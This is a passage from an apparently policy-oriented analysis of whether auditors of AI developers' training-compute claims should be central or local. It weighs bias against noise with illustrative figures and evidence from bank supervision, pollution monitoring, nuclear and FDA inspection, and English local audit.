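The following percentages are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI auditors. Suppose a local auditor's estimates vary by only 5% because it knows its developer well, but are 10% too low on average because it tends to accept the developer's view of which jobs count. A central auditor's estimates are unbiased but vary by 12% because it knows the systems less well.

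- Local: √(10² + 5²) = 11.2%
- Central: √(0² + 12²) = 12%

The local auditor is slightly more accurate. If its bias were above √(12² − 5²), or 10.9%, the central auditor would be more accurate. Because the formula squares bias and noise, the larger of the two has more effect on the error. Eliminating the local auditor's noise would reduce its error only from 11.2% to 10%, while halving its bias would reduce it to 7.1%.

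The comparison also depends on the assumption that the central auditor is unbiased. If its method were wrong by 5% on average, its total error would be 13%, and the local auditor would be more accurate as long as its own bias stayed below 12%. But the bank models suggest that a biased local auditor may also put in less effort. If that raised its noise to 8%, its total error would be 12.8%, and an unbiased central auditor would be more accurate.

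The local auditor's smaller total error does not make it better at classifying runs near a threshold. Suppose the true total is 1.08 × 10^26 and errors are normally distributed. The local auditor would correctly place the run above the threshold about 30% of the time, because its bias pulls most of its estimates below the threshold. The central auditor would do so about 73% of the time. For a run of 0.92 × 10^26, the central auditor would wrongly place it above the threshold about 23% of the time, and the local auditor would almost never do so. If legislators worry more about missing a run that the law covers than about flagging one it doesn't, they should prefer the central auditor in this example.

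### Several auditors of the same claim

If several auditors estimate the same total, averaging their figures cancels out some of the noise. How much depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If each has noise s, and every pair of auditors has errors with correlation r, the average of k estimates has variance

s² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

A correlation of 0 means that one auditor's error says nothing about another's, while a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. The formula has two parts because more auditors can reduce only the part of the error that they don't share. With s at 12%, the error of the average is:

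| Number of auditors | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

Three auditors with independent errors would reduce the error from 12% to 6.9%, but only to 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of auditors would do better than two independent ones. Auditors of a compute claim could easily have correlated errors, because they might take utilisation from the same dashboard or use the same default value. A regulator would therefore learn more from a second audit that uses different evidence, such as power readings or a partial re-run, than from one that repeats the same calculation.

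Averaging auditors' estimates does not reduce a bias that all the auditors share. Averaging the estimates of three local auditors from the earlier example, each with a 10% bias and 5% independent noise, would give an average error of 10.4%, compared with 11.2% for one of them alone.

If each developer has its own auditor, individual claims get none of this benefit, because each run is estimated only once. Averaging would improve only the estimate of the industry's total, which would be accurate to 5.4% if five developers' runs were the same size and their auditors had independent errors of 12%.

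An audit may also end in a yes-or-no decision, which cannot be averaged. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed how organisations combine such decisions in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both the first reviewer and the one above approve it. In their polyarchy, approval from either reviewer is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

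Suppose a developer claims that a run was below the threshold. An auditor clears 90% of true claims and, mistakenly, 20% of false ones. If two auditors' errors are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Rule | True claims cleared | False claims cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two auditors must clear the claim | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two auditors may clear it | 99% | 36% |

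False claims may be rare, in which case requiring both auditors to agree would prevent few wrongful clearances. If 5% of claims are false, requiring the second auditor's agreement instead of relying on one auditor would prevent 0.8 wrongful clearances per 100 claims but lead to about 8.6 more wrongful rejections. Before counting the cost of the second audit, it would be worthwhile only if a missed false claim did at least about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. It would be cheaper to use the second auditor only for runs near a threshold, where false claims are presumably more common.

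A developer free to shop around among several local auditors can turn them into a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. If each of five auditors clears a false claim 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a developer that asks them in turn would get a false claim cleared 67% of the time. Correlated errors would make shopping around less effective, because the auditors would tend to refuse the same claims. Local auditors therefore need either a rule that any refusal triggers a further check or a ban on taking a refused claim to another auditor.

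### What changes with only a handful of developers?

Some arguments against central control depend on the centre having too much to watch. Hayek's planners had to plan a whole economy, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with too many subordinates approves proposals she has no time to study. But only six companies signed the White House Accord, so a central body could place a team with each. In the bank models, this would reduce the extra cost of gathering information centrally, and so favour central or joint supervision. Aghion and Tirole also conclude that a very well-informed boss should keep the right to decide, because the subordinate's initiative adds little.

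There are few developers, but each one may still be hard to understand. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips may run more kinds of work than a central team can follow. A team that stays long enough to follow them is effectively a local auditor, even though the central body still employs it. These models can't be used to predict whether the team would also acquire a local auditor's bias, because they take that bias as given. That is an empirical question.

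A small industry also makes it less useful to compare developers with each other, which is one of the main advantages of a central auditor. If five developers report utilisation of around 40% and the sixth reports 30%, the sixth may have understated its compute or may have a less efficient cluster. The auditor can't tell which is more likely from only six figures, though it might find a pattern if it had several hundred.

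Measuring and correcting a local auditor's bias would also be difficult. A central auditor could re-audit some of the same runs and average the differences between the two estimates. With the invented figures above, each difference would have 13% noise, so after nine runs the central auditor would know the local bias to within about 4.3 percentage points. Subtracting the estimated bias would reduce the local auditor's error from 11.2% to 6.6%, which is much better than either auditor achieves alone. But nine large runs by one developer could take years, and the bias might have changed by then. Smaller runs would provide the data sooner, but they would help only if the local auditor makes the same kinds of mistakes on them.

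Several auditors of the same claim are also unlikely to be independent in a small industry. The people who understand very large training clusters mostly learned about them at the same few companies, so they may share assumptions about what is normal. Hiring a third firm would then add less than the formula for independent errors suggests. For the same reason, a central body that recruits from those companies may be more biased than the bank models assume.

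A local compute auditor might be less reluctant to report bad news than a local bank supervisor, unless the developer could respond by hiring a different auditor. A supervisor may hesitate because closing a bank is drastic, whereas a finding that a training run passed 10^26 operations mostly means that the developer has to publish documents and file reports.

The models of joint supervision also assume that local supervisors report their findings truthfully. A central body can enforce this for hard information by checking a sample of the original logs. It can't do the same for a local auditor's impression that a team's records are unreliable, because the auditor can leave that out of the report. Joint supervision should therefore work best where developers have to keep detailed, standardised records, although such records would also make it easier for a central auditor to work alone.

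## What happened to accuracy when other fields centralised or dispersed their inspectors?

Governments have many times moved inspectors closer to or further from the organisations they inspect. Economists have measured the results most carefully in banking. Their studies mostly measure strictness, such as how often examiners downgrade a bank or how much capital they make it hold. A stricter inspector is more accurate only if the others were too lenient. Checking this requires an independent record of the truth, such as which borrowers later defaulted, and few of the studies have one. When governments moved inspectors, they also tended to change other things, including the inspectors' pay, training and equipment.

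### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks choose between a national and a state charter, and their choice determines who supervises them. A simple comparison of banks under federal and state supervisors is misleading because a bank that plans to take risks may pick the supervisor it expects to be more lenient. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed regulators in 2007 as its existing ones grew more critical of its lending.

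Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, got round this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns at most healthy state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve or the deposit insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Because the turns follow a fixed schedule regardless of a bank's condition, both kinds of examiner should, over many rotations, see the same banks in the same average health. A consistent difference between their ratings must therefore be caused by the examiners or by how banks respond to them. As a check, Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for each bank's size, profits and capital, which hardly changed the results.

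The study uses bank examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners sum up a bank's condition in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation.

Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, including 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse, and 45% of the upgrades. Agarwal and colleagues describe them as almost twice as likely to downgrade a bank, though the ratio of federal to state downgrades was 1.6 to 1 overall, 2.7 to 1 for the Federal Reserve and 1.5 to 1 for the FDIC. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgment.

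Most examinations leave the rating unchanged, so the average effect is small. A federal examination worsened the rating by about 0.07 points on average, and the next state examination improved it by about 0.05. The difference between examiners is larger relative to how much a bank's rating usually varies, at about a third of a standard deviation.

Banks also reported more overdue and nonperforming loans, held more capital and made lower profits in the quarters after a federal examination. Each extra quarter under a federal examiner shifted these figures by 3% to 5% of a standard deviation. Lending grew at the same rate under both types of examiner. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination, so they seem to have known which examiner was stricter.

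The extra bad loans that banks reported under federal supervision are the closest the rotation comes to measuring accuracy. A change of examiner does not make borrowers fall behind on their payments, so the banks were probably either hiding bad loans under the state examiner or overstating them under the federal one. Nobody rechecked the loans to find out which.

Agarwal and colleagues found that in states where examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, more banks later failed, banks repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 crisis, and the FDIC had to sell troubled banks' assets at bigger discounts. A gap between a bank's federal and state ratings that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher chance of the bank later becoming a "problem bank".

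Regulators define a "problem bank" as one rated 4 or 5, so the result for individual banks partly uses ratings to predict other ratings. The link between leniency and bank failures avoids this circularity because failures are not defined by ratings, but Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading it as causal. Lenient examiners were not randomly assigned to states, and a weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures. The gap between state and federal ratings did widen by about half when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher.

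### The state regulators' reply

The state regulators' professional association, CSBS (2012), objected to an earlier draft of the study, arguing that the two kinds of examination are not independent because state and federal agencies share findings and discuss ratings whoever leads the examination. Staff from both often attend meetings with a bank's directors, particularly when they expect a downgrade. In a joint examination, both agencies settle the rating, so it makes little sense to attribute it to one of them.

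Cooperation of this kind should bring the ratings closer together, so it is a poor explanation for a persistent gap. It could still explain part of the gap if the agencies tended to leave unwelcome downgrades until the federal regulator's turn to examine. Agarwal and colleagues got the same results when they excluded banks above $250 million, which the FDIC and the states usually examine together, so joint examinations are not the cause. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Amit Seru, one of the four economists, said the results also held when they included banks rated 4 or 5.

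The association's other main objection, that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one, is harder to answer. It argued that examiners have to use judgment, and that a state examiner may know that a local downturn calls for a different approach than would suit the rest of the country. A weakness can also appear in one examination but cause damage only by the next, so a downgrade doesn't prove that the earlier rating was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues largely concede this when they say that the ideal number of problem banks is above zero and that it is hard to tell whether leniency was good or bad overall. The abstract of the 2014 published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* is more cautious than the 2013 draft, saying only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

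The explanation for the leniency also changed between drafts. In the draft that the association criticised, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) attributed some of it to capture by the industry. A year later, they found no support for corruption as a cause. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter, which they took as a sign that those states had better examiners. They instead attributed the leniency to concern for the local economy and a lack of resources. States that spent more of their budget on training, and those with more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings closer to those of the federal agencies.

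The part of the result about protecting the local economy may not carry over to a private firm auditing an AI developer's training compute, because the firm has no local economy to protect. The part about examiners' training probably does. An auditor that can't afford to hire people who understand large training clusters may miss things and so appear lenient, even if it has no wish to please the developer. Federal and state examiners also differ in their employer, their resources and their view of the local economy, as well as in how central they are, so the rotation shows the combined effect of all these differences.

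### Germany's large banks under a European supervisor

In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of about 130 of the euro area's largest banks, mostly those with assets above €30 billion. National supervisors kept the rest. This arrangement, the Single Supervisory Mechanism, produced one of the few direct comparisons of accuracy between central and national supervision.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied 43 German banks, of which 29 moved to the central supervisor and 14 stayed with the national one. All 43 used their own statistical models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. That estimate feeds into the loan's "risk weight", which determines how much capital the bank must hold against the loan. A lower estimate reduces the capital required, so banks have a reason to keep it low. Supervisors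 approve the models, review them every year and can demand changes.

Two banks often lend to the same company, much as two auditors might estimate the compute of one training run. Haselmann and colleagues used quarterly loan records from 2008 to 2017 to compare what a bank that moved and a bank that stayed reported about the same borrower at the same time. Both banks should have reported any difficulty the borrower got into, so the comparison removes the effect of changes in the borrower's condition.

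After the move, the banks under central supervision saw their risk weights rise by 7.1 percentage points relative to the other banks, and their estimates of the probability of default rose by 4.1%. Actual loss rates on the same loans did not change noticeably, so the loans had not become riskier. Haselmann and colleagues also tested a false dividing line at €15 billion among banks that had stayed with the national supervisor, and found no effect.

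The size of the effect depended on who was in the supervisory teams. The European Central Bank was short of staff at first and left the teams for its smaller, simpler banks mostly to national supervisors. Excluding those banks, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points. Among banks of similar size, those whose teams had a smaller share of local staff also reported higher risk weights.

These results alone show only that the central supervisor was stricter, but Haselmann and colleagues also found that the national supervisor had been too easy on large banks. Before the move, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks did for the same borrowers, even though the large banks' loss rates on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. After the move, the difference in risk weights disappeared. The central supervisor therefore seems to have removed a bias in favour of large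 banks.

Haselmann and colleagues suspect that large banks had more influence over the national supervisor because they could offer better jobs and spend more on lobbying. Banks with heavy losses got no special treatment, which suggests that the supervisor was not mainly trying to protect the local economy. This is nearly the opposite of the American explanation. Local bias seems to have more than one possible cause, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

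### Less bias, but also less information

The same study also measures accuracy against what later happened. A good model ranks a bank's borrowers from riskiest to safest with most of the eventual defaulters near the top. The accuracy ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

| Banks | Accuracy ratio before the move | Accuracy ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, more complex banks that moved to the central supervisor | 0.634 | 0.614 |
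| Banks that stayed with the national supervisor | 0.518 | 0.585 |

The accuracy ratio can be converted into the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who didn't. This chance is (1 + accuracy ratio) ÷ 2. It fell from 81.7% to 80.7% at the banks that moved and rose from 75.9% to 79.2% at the banks that stayed.

Haselmann and colleagues conclude that national supervisors had better information. As further evidence, they report that the larger banks' estimates became 6% less spread out than those of the banks that stayed under national supervision. They argue that a well-informed supervisor would push for models that separate good borrowers sharply from bad ones, while a poorly informed one would accept similar estimates for everybody.

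The central supervisor reduced bias by correcting estimates that had been too low across a whole group of banks, but noise increased as the models became slightly worse at distinguishing between borrowers. A central compute auditor that applied one utilisation figure to every developer could likewise correct a shared bias but measure the differences between developers less accurately.

The evidence that centralisation lost information is weaker than the evidence that it removed bias. The fall of 0.02 is small, and most of the contrast comes from improvement at the banks that stayed, which started with much poorer models and had more room to improve. The ratios also describe the banks' models, which supervisors influence only indirectly. And the central supervisor was new and understaffed, so its disadvantage in information might have shrunk with time.

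The European Central Bank also thoroughly reviewed the banks' assets before it took over their supervision, which could have raised risk weights regardless of who supervised the banks afterwards. The increase remained when Haselmann and colleagues left out the period between the announcement and the takeover, but leaving out that period would not remove any lasting effect of the review.

*Transnational banking supervision, distance-to-distress and credit risk* (Alves, Marques and Silva, 2022) compared the banks that moved with banks of similar size and complexity in European countries outside the scheme. The banks that moved ended up further from financial distress. But a bank can become safer because its supervisor demands more of it, even if the supervisor knows no more about its loans.

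Central supervision also shifted some risk to smaller banks. The banks that moved to central supervision cut their lending to a given company by about 10% relative to the banks that stayed, and they cut most for the riskiest borrowers. Smaller banks, still under the gentler supervisor, took on more of this business. A central compute auditor that covered only the largest developers might similarly give companies a reason to place work with firms it didn't audit.

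### Closing the local office

In the American and German comparisons, both the inspectors' employer and their distance from the bank changed. Office closures come closer to isolating the effect of distance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises nationally chartered banks from a headquarters in Washington and more than 60 field offices. When it closes a field office, the banks that office covered keep the same regulator and the same rules, but their examiners have further to travel.

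Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, traced office openings and closures through three decades of the agency's internal telephone directories. They compared the affected banks with others in the same metropolitan area in the same quarter, using about 280,000 quarterly observations of individual banks. The agency mostly closed small offices when a larger office nearby was losing business, and merged the two, so trouble at the banks is unlikely to have caused the closures.

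The same economists report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) that after a closure, the ratio of a bank's core capital to its assets fell by 3.7% relative to unaffected banks. For a bank with a ratio of 8%, that would mean a fall to about 7.7%. The banks paid the money out to shareholders rather than losing it, raising dividends by 10% more than other banks did. The effect on capital appeared after about a year and lasted for more than four years.

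More of the affected banks failed, mainly two to three years after the closure. The increase was three to five failures per 10,000 quarterly observations, or roughly 0.5 to 0.8 per 100 banks over four years. The lower estimate comes from the stricter comparison and is only marginally significant.

Two further checks support the idea that the closures were responsible. Banks near a newly opened office increased their capital, and state-chartered banks, which have other supervisors, did not react to closures in the same places. The effect grew with the extra driving time in some comparisons, but in the strictest one it clearly did so for only one size group of banks.

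Headquarters received the banks' capital ratios every quarter throughout, so the local examiners contributed something else. They may have had a better idea of how risky the loans were, or a better chance of talking a bank out of a large dividend. Gopalan and colleagues (2021) described the value of local supervision partly as collecting information. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a nearby examiner knows nothing extra but is harder to ignore.

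*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, comes closer to measuring accuracy. It covers office closures by all three federal bank regulators between 2002 and 2013, and compares small community banks that lost their supervisor's local office with others in the same county. The affected banks expanded their lending by 6% to 10%, with much of the growth in riskier loans such as commercial property. They also set aside less money for expected losses, and set it aside later.

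Banks hit by closures before the 2008–09 crisis had more bad loans and more failures during it. Their reported provisions fell while their later losses rose, which suggests the figures became less accurate as the examiner moved away. The comparison is between groups of banks, and part of the rise in losses came from the new lending. The parallel with compute claims is still useful because in both cases the inspected company produces the number and the inspector's job is to keep it accurate.

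An agency can also lose staff when it moves an office. Lim and colleagues describe earlier work by Kandrac and Schlusche on a savings bank regulator whose office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. The banks it supervised became riskier, but most of the examiners had resigned when the office moved, so it's unclear whether the cause was distance or the loss of experienced staff. A government that replaced local compute auditors with a new central body would risk the same loss of experience, at least until the new staff had learned the developers' systems.

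The results of the office closures are consistent with the finding that federal examiners are stricter than state ones. Federal and state examiners answered to different authorities, while the closures left examiners under the same authority but further from the banks. Together, the studies suggest that inspectors do better when they answer to a central body and work close to the banks.

### Pollution readings in China

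Air pollution offers the clearest comparison between reported and true figures. Local officials in Chinese cities used to be responsible for collecting and reporting pollution readings, and their superiors judged them partly on the results. From 2013, the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings directly to a national system.

Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and after cities switched to new monitors. Real pollution might rise or fall over a year for many reasons, but a new monitor would not make it jump on the day of the switch. Reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to breathe in) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, but satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump.

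If the automatic readings were right, the old reports had been about 26% too low. The satellite data confirm that the air had not suddenly become dirtier, but they can't confirm the 26% figure, because haze in a column of air is only a rough guide to the particles near the ground. Residents seem to have learned something from the new figures, since online searches for face masks and air filters also rose.

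This is an improvement in accuracy, not just strictness, but it is less clear that central control caused it. The government changed the equipment at the same time as it took control of the data from local officials, and either change could have raised the readings. Officials who controlled an automatic monitor might still have influenced it, for instance by cleaning the air around it. An honest local office with the same equipment might have reported the same figures as the national system.

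For AI, the result supports using meters that the developer doesn't control. It provides much less evidence about whether to centralise judgment, because a pollution monitor measures a quantity that nobody needs to interpret. A power meter at a data centre measures electricity just as directly, but someone still has to interpret the reading to check a compute claim.

### One nuclear regulator with four regional offices

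A central body can still apply its rules inconsistently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees every commercial reactor in the country under one inspection process. Its inspectors work from four regional offices, and each plant has resident inspectors year-round.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found large regional differences in the number of lesser safety violations that inspectors recorded at nuclear reactors between 2000 and 2012 (*Nuclear Power*, 2013). Lesser violations made up 98% of all findings. The Associated Press, reporting on the study, calculated that inspectors in the western region had recorded more than two and a half times as many per reactor as those in the Southeast. The regions differed less in the number of serious violations.

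The pattern makes sense if inspectors agree about serious problems and differ over small ones. An NRC inspector who finds a minor fault must decide whether it is significant enough to record, and one region may record faults that another would leave out. Compute auditors would face similar decisions about whether a small experiment contributed to the final model. A shared rule book would reduce these differences but not eliminate them.

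Nobody knows which region was more accurate. The western plants may have had more faults, or inspectors there may have looked harder or recorded trivial matters that inspectors elsewhere dealt with in conversation. The GAO had no independent count of the real faults, and it recommended that the NRC fully analyse the differences, which the NRC had not yet done. Sending inspectors from different regions to the same plants, much as the American bank rotation does with examiners, could show which region was more accurate.

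The NRC case shows that a regulator can have one set of rules for more than a decade and still record very different results in different places. It compares results within one agency over a single period, with no switch from local to central inspection, so it can't show whether separate state regulators would have differed more.

### England after the Audit Commission

England, by contrast, dispersed a central system. The Audit Commission used to appoint the auditors of councils and other local public bodies, set their fees and check their work. Its own staff carried out about 70% of the audits, and private firms did the rest. The government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the Commission. It transferred the in-house work to private firms in 2012 and closed the Commission in 2015.

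Several organisations took over its other duties. The National Audit Office wrote the code that auditors follow, the Financial Reporting Council inspected the largest audits, and a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments chose auditors for the great majority of councils. Because few councils picked their own firms, the auditors were never fully "local". Dispersal mostly affected the oversight of auditors, and no single body was responsible for making the whole system work.

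The audits then fell badly behind schedule. Auditors completed 57% of the audits for 2018–19 by the target date, 45% for 2019–20, 9% for 2020–21 and 1% for 2022–23. By September 2023, 918 audits were outstanding.

It is tempting to blame abolition for this, but the dates fit poorly. Auditors completed 87% of the audits for 2017–18 on time, three years after the Commission closed. Several other things changed at around the point when delays set in:

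- the government had brought the deadline forward by two months, to the end of July;
- new contracts cut the standard fees by a further 23%;
- after the collapse of large companies such as Carillion, the Financial Reporting Council demanded more work from auditors, especially on the value of property and pensions;
- firms struggled to recruit staff with experience of council accounts;
- some councils had made complicated commercial investments, and many had cut their own finance teams.

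The pandemic then made all of this worse. Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, thought fees were at least 25% too low for the work required. He also criticised the lack of coordination and recommended a single body to oversee local audit. Abolition may well have contributed to the problems through this lack of coordination. A central body responsible for fees, contracts and quality could have noticed that they conflicted, but it could also have cut fees too far.

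These figures measure how late the audits were, not how accurate, and a late audit may still be correct. To clear the backlog, the government set a final date of 13 December 2024 for all accounts up to 2022–23, and auditors who had not finished had to say that they could not give an opinion. They did this for hundreds of sets of accounts. This reduced the backlog but left readers of those accounts with no assurance that the figures were right.

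In December 2024 ministers announced that they would bring most of the oversight back together in a Local Audit Office. In July 2025 they introduced the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill, which would create the office. It would appoint auditors, manage their contracts, set the code of practice and oversee quality. Private firms would still do most of the audits, though the office might eventually employ some auditors.

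For AI, the main risk suggested by the English experience is a shortage of auditors. From 2028 each large developer in Illinois must find its own auditor, and no state body is responsible for ensuring that enough qualified firms exist. If several developers need the same few specialists at once, some compute or capability claims could go unchecked for months, however good the auditors are.

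## Does a long relationship make an auditor more accurate or more lenient?

If only a few firms can audit frontier developers, the same auditors will probably return to the same developers year after year. A returning auditor has soft information that a newcomer lacks, so it knows where to look. But an auditor that found nothing wrong last year may check less carefully this year, and one that has long worked alongside the developer's staff may be reluctant to report them.

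In the error formula used earlier, learning reduces noise and familiarity adds bias. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor's noise is 12% divided by the square root of its years with the developer, and that its bias starts at zero and grows by two percentage points a year.

| Year with the developer | Bias | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 8.5% | 8.7% |
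| 3 | 4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 6% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 8% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 4.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 12% | 4.5% | 12.8% |

This auditor is most accurate in its third year, and by the seventh it is less accurate than a newcomer. A regulator should still keep it beyond the third year, because a replacement would start again at 12%. The average squared error over a whole posting is lowest if each auditor stays for four years. If the bias grew by only one point a year, the best term would be seven years.

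Nobody has measured whether a long relationship makes AI auditors more accurate or more lenient. Researchers have looked for both among inspectors and accountants, and the evidence that familiarity has an effect is clearer for inspectors.

### Inspectors who come back

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness and priorities, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than an inspector returning for a second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a restaurant.

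Private factory auditors show a similar pattern. Big brands hire them to check whether suppliers follow a code of conduct on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers and found that teams reported fewer violations at suppliers they had audited before. An earlier summary (Toffel, 2015) describes the effect for individual auditors who had visited the factory before, so it concerns people and not only the firms that employ them.

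Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations. An auditor who has seen many factories is therefore probably better at spotting problems, even though auditors report fewer violations when they keep returning to the same factory. For AI, this favours auditors who have worked with several developers. A central body can arrange that more easily than a firm with one client, but it will be hard for either while there are only about half a dozen frontier developers.

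A returning inspector may report fewer violations because the site has fixed its problems, so violation counts are weak evidence of accuracy. George Ball, who studies product quality at Indiana University, made this objection to earlier research in an interview with Today's Medical Developments. He preferred to look at product recalls, which he called "hard to manipulate".

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used later recalls to test the accuracy of inspections at medical device plants. An inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can end with no action, a request for voluntary changes, or official action. If inspectors are accurate, plants with worse inspection results should have more recalls later. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates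 linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

Inspection results predicted recalls only when the inspector was new to the plant. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Enno Siemsen, one of Ball's co-authors, suggested that familiarity with the inspector might let a plant relax its standards.

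The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* offers little evidence that the FDA sends inspectors back to plants already in trouble, which would be an innocent explanation for the increase. An inspector's experience of a plant had no detectable link to the plant's recent recalls or its previous inspection result. Inspectors did return more often to plants making the highest-risk devices, but the analysis adjusts for device type. The increase also remained when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual inspectors.

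The appendix also reports that inspectors with more experience of a plant were not clearly more or less likely to end an inspection with official action, which complicates the idea that inspectors become too friendly to report anything. They seem to have kept finding serious faults about as often, but their findings were a weaker predictor of which plants would have recalls. A regulator that tracked only how often its inspectors took action would have missed this decline.

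Of the 1,570 repeat visits, 73% were back-to-back, meaning the same inspector had made the previous visit. Each additional back-to-back visit was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher. When an inspector returned after a colleague had visited in between, the risk was about 40% lower. This suggests that knowing a plant helps an inspector as long as somebody else has inspected it in the meantime.

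These results warrant some caution because only 171 inspections were third visits, only 423 repeat visits followed a colleague's visit, and the FDA did not assign inspectors at random. Recalls are also a less objective measure than Ball implies, because manufacturers start most of them, and a careful company may recall products that a careless one would leave on sale.

Ball and colleagues estimated that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year (20% of the total) for an extra $800,000 in travel, or $8,000 per recall avoided. They based this estimate on a statistical model, not a trial. Rotation would cost more in AI because a new auditor would have to learn how the training cluster works as well as travel to it.

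### Replacing the person or the firm

All of this evidence is about individuals or small teams. The FDA had a long relationship with every plant, whichever inspector it sent. The results are therefore a reason to change who visits, but they don't show that an audit organisation should give up a client.

In financial auditing, American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, but the company may keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

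Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no evidence that audit quality declined over a partner's term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Their paper, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

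Audits took more hours after a new partner arrived, even though fees fell, and then took fewer hours as the partner's term went on. Quality did not fall with the hours, so the partners probably became more efficient as they learned about the client. This learning effect came without any measurable harm from familiarity.

The results for accountants may differ from those for device inspectors partly because an audit partner leads a large team, and most of the team and the working papers stay when the partner leaves. Firms also use "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the work before taking over. In addition, the five-year limit kept the researchers from observing partners in year ten. The finding shows that five years is not obviously too long for a partner in a well-staffed firm, but it doesn't cover unlimited terms.

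Changing the whole audit firm is riskier than rotating partners on schedule. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) reported in the working-paper version of *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* that switches of firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than scheduled rotations and more likely to affect quality. In older research on firms, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting by American companies was more likely in the first three years with an audit firm, and found no increase when the firm had stayed for a long time.

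Some of that early weakness may come from which clients change auditors, rather than from how much a new auditor has yet to learn. A company that is hiding something has a reason to leave an auditor who is close to finding it, so new auditors may get more than their share of dishonest clients. Scheduled rotation avoids this problem because auditors leave on a fixed date, so the partner study is better evidence than comparisons of audit firms that clients chose to leave.

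For audits of AI developers, this suggests keeping the same audit organisation and replacing the lead auditor on a schedule. That only works if the organisation has enough people. If the audit team is one person, replacing them leaves only their notes, and developers such as those covered by the Illinois law can insist that some of those notes stay on their premises.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

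The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to get the benefits of a long relationship while limiting the risks. It stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The inspectors work at the plant all year and get to know its equipment and staff. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees.

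The NRC has long limited inspectors' time at one plant, usually to seven years. An inspector then moves to another plant with general experience of reactors, the kind of experience that made factory auditors more likely to find problems. Because each plant has at least two inspectors, the NRC can also replace one while the other stays to explain how things work there.

Residents work for the regulator, so a plant that dislikes their findings can't replace them. Colleagues from a regional office also visit for specialised inspections. This resembles the arrangement that did best in the medical-device study, where a colleague's visit came between two visits by the same inspector.

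Nobody seems to have tested the resident inspectors' accuracy by comparing plants with and without them, which would be difficult because every plant has at least two. Their presence did not prevent the large regional differences in recorded minor violations described earlier. The seven-year limit is a practical judgment about when familiarity becomes a problem, and no measurement accompanies it of how an inspector's accuracy changes between the second year and the seventh.

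### The first embedded evaluators

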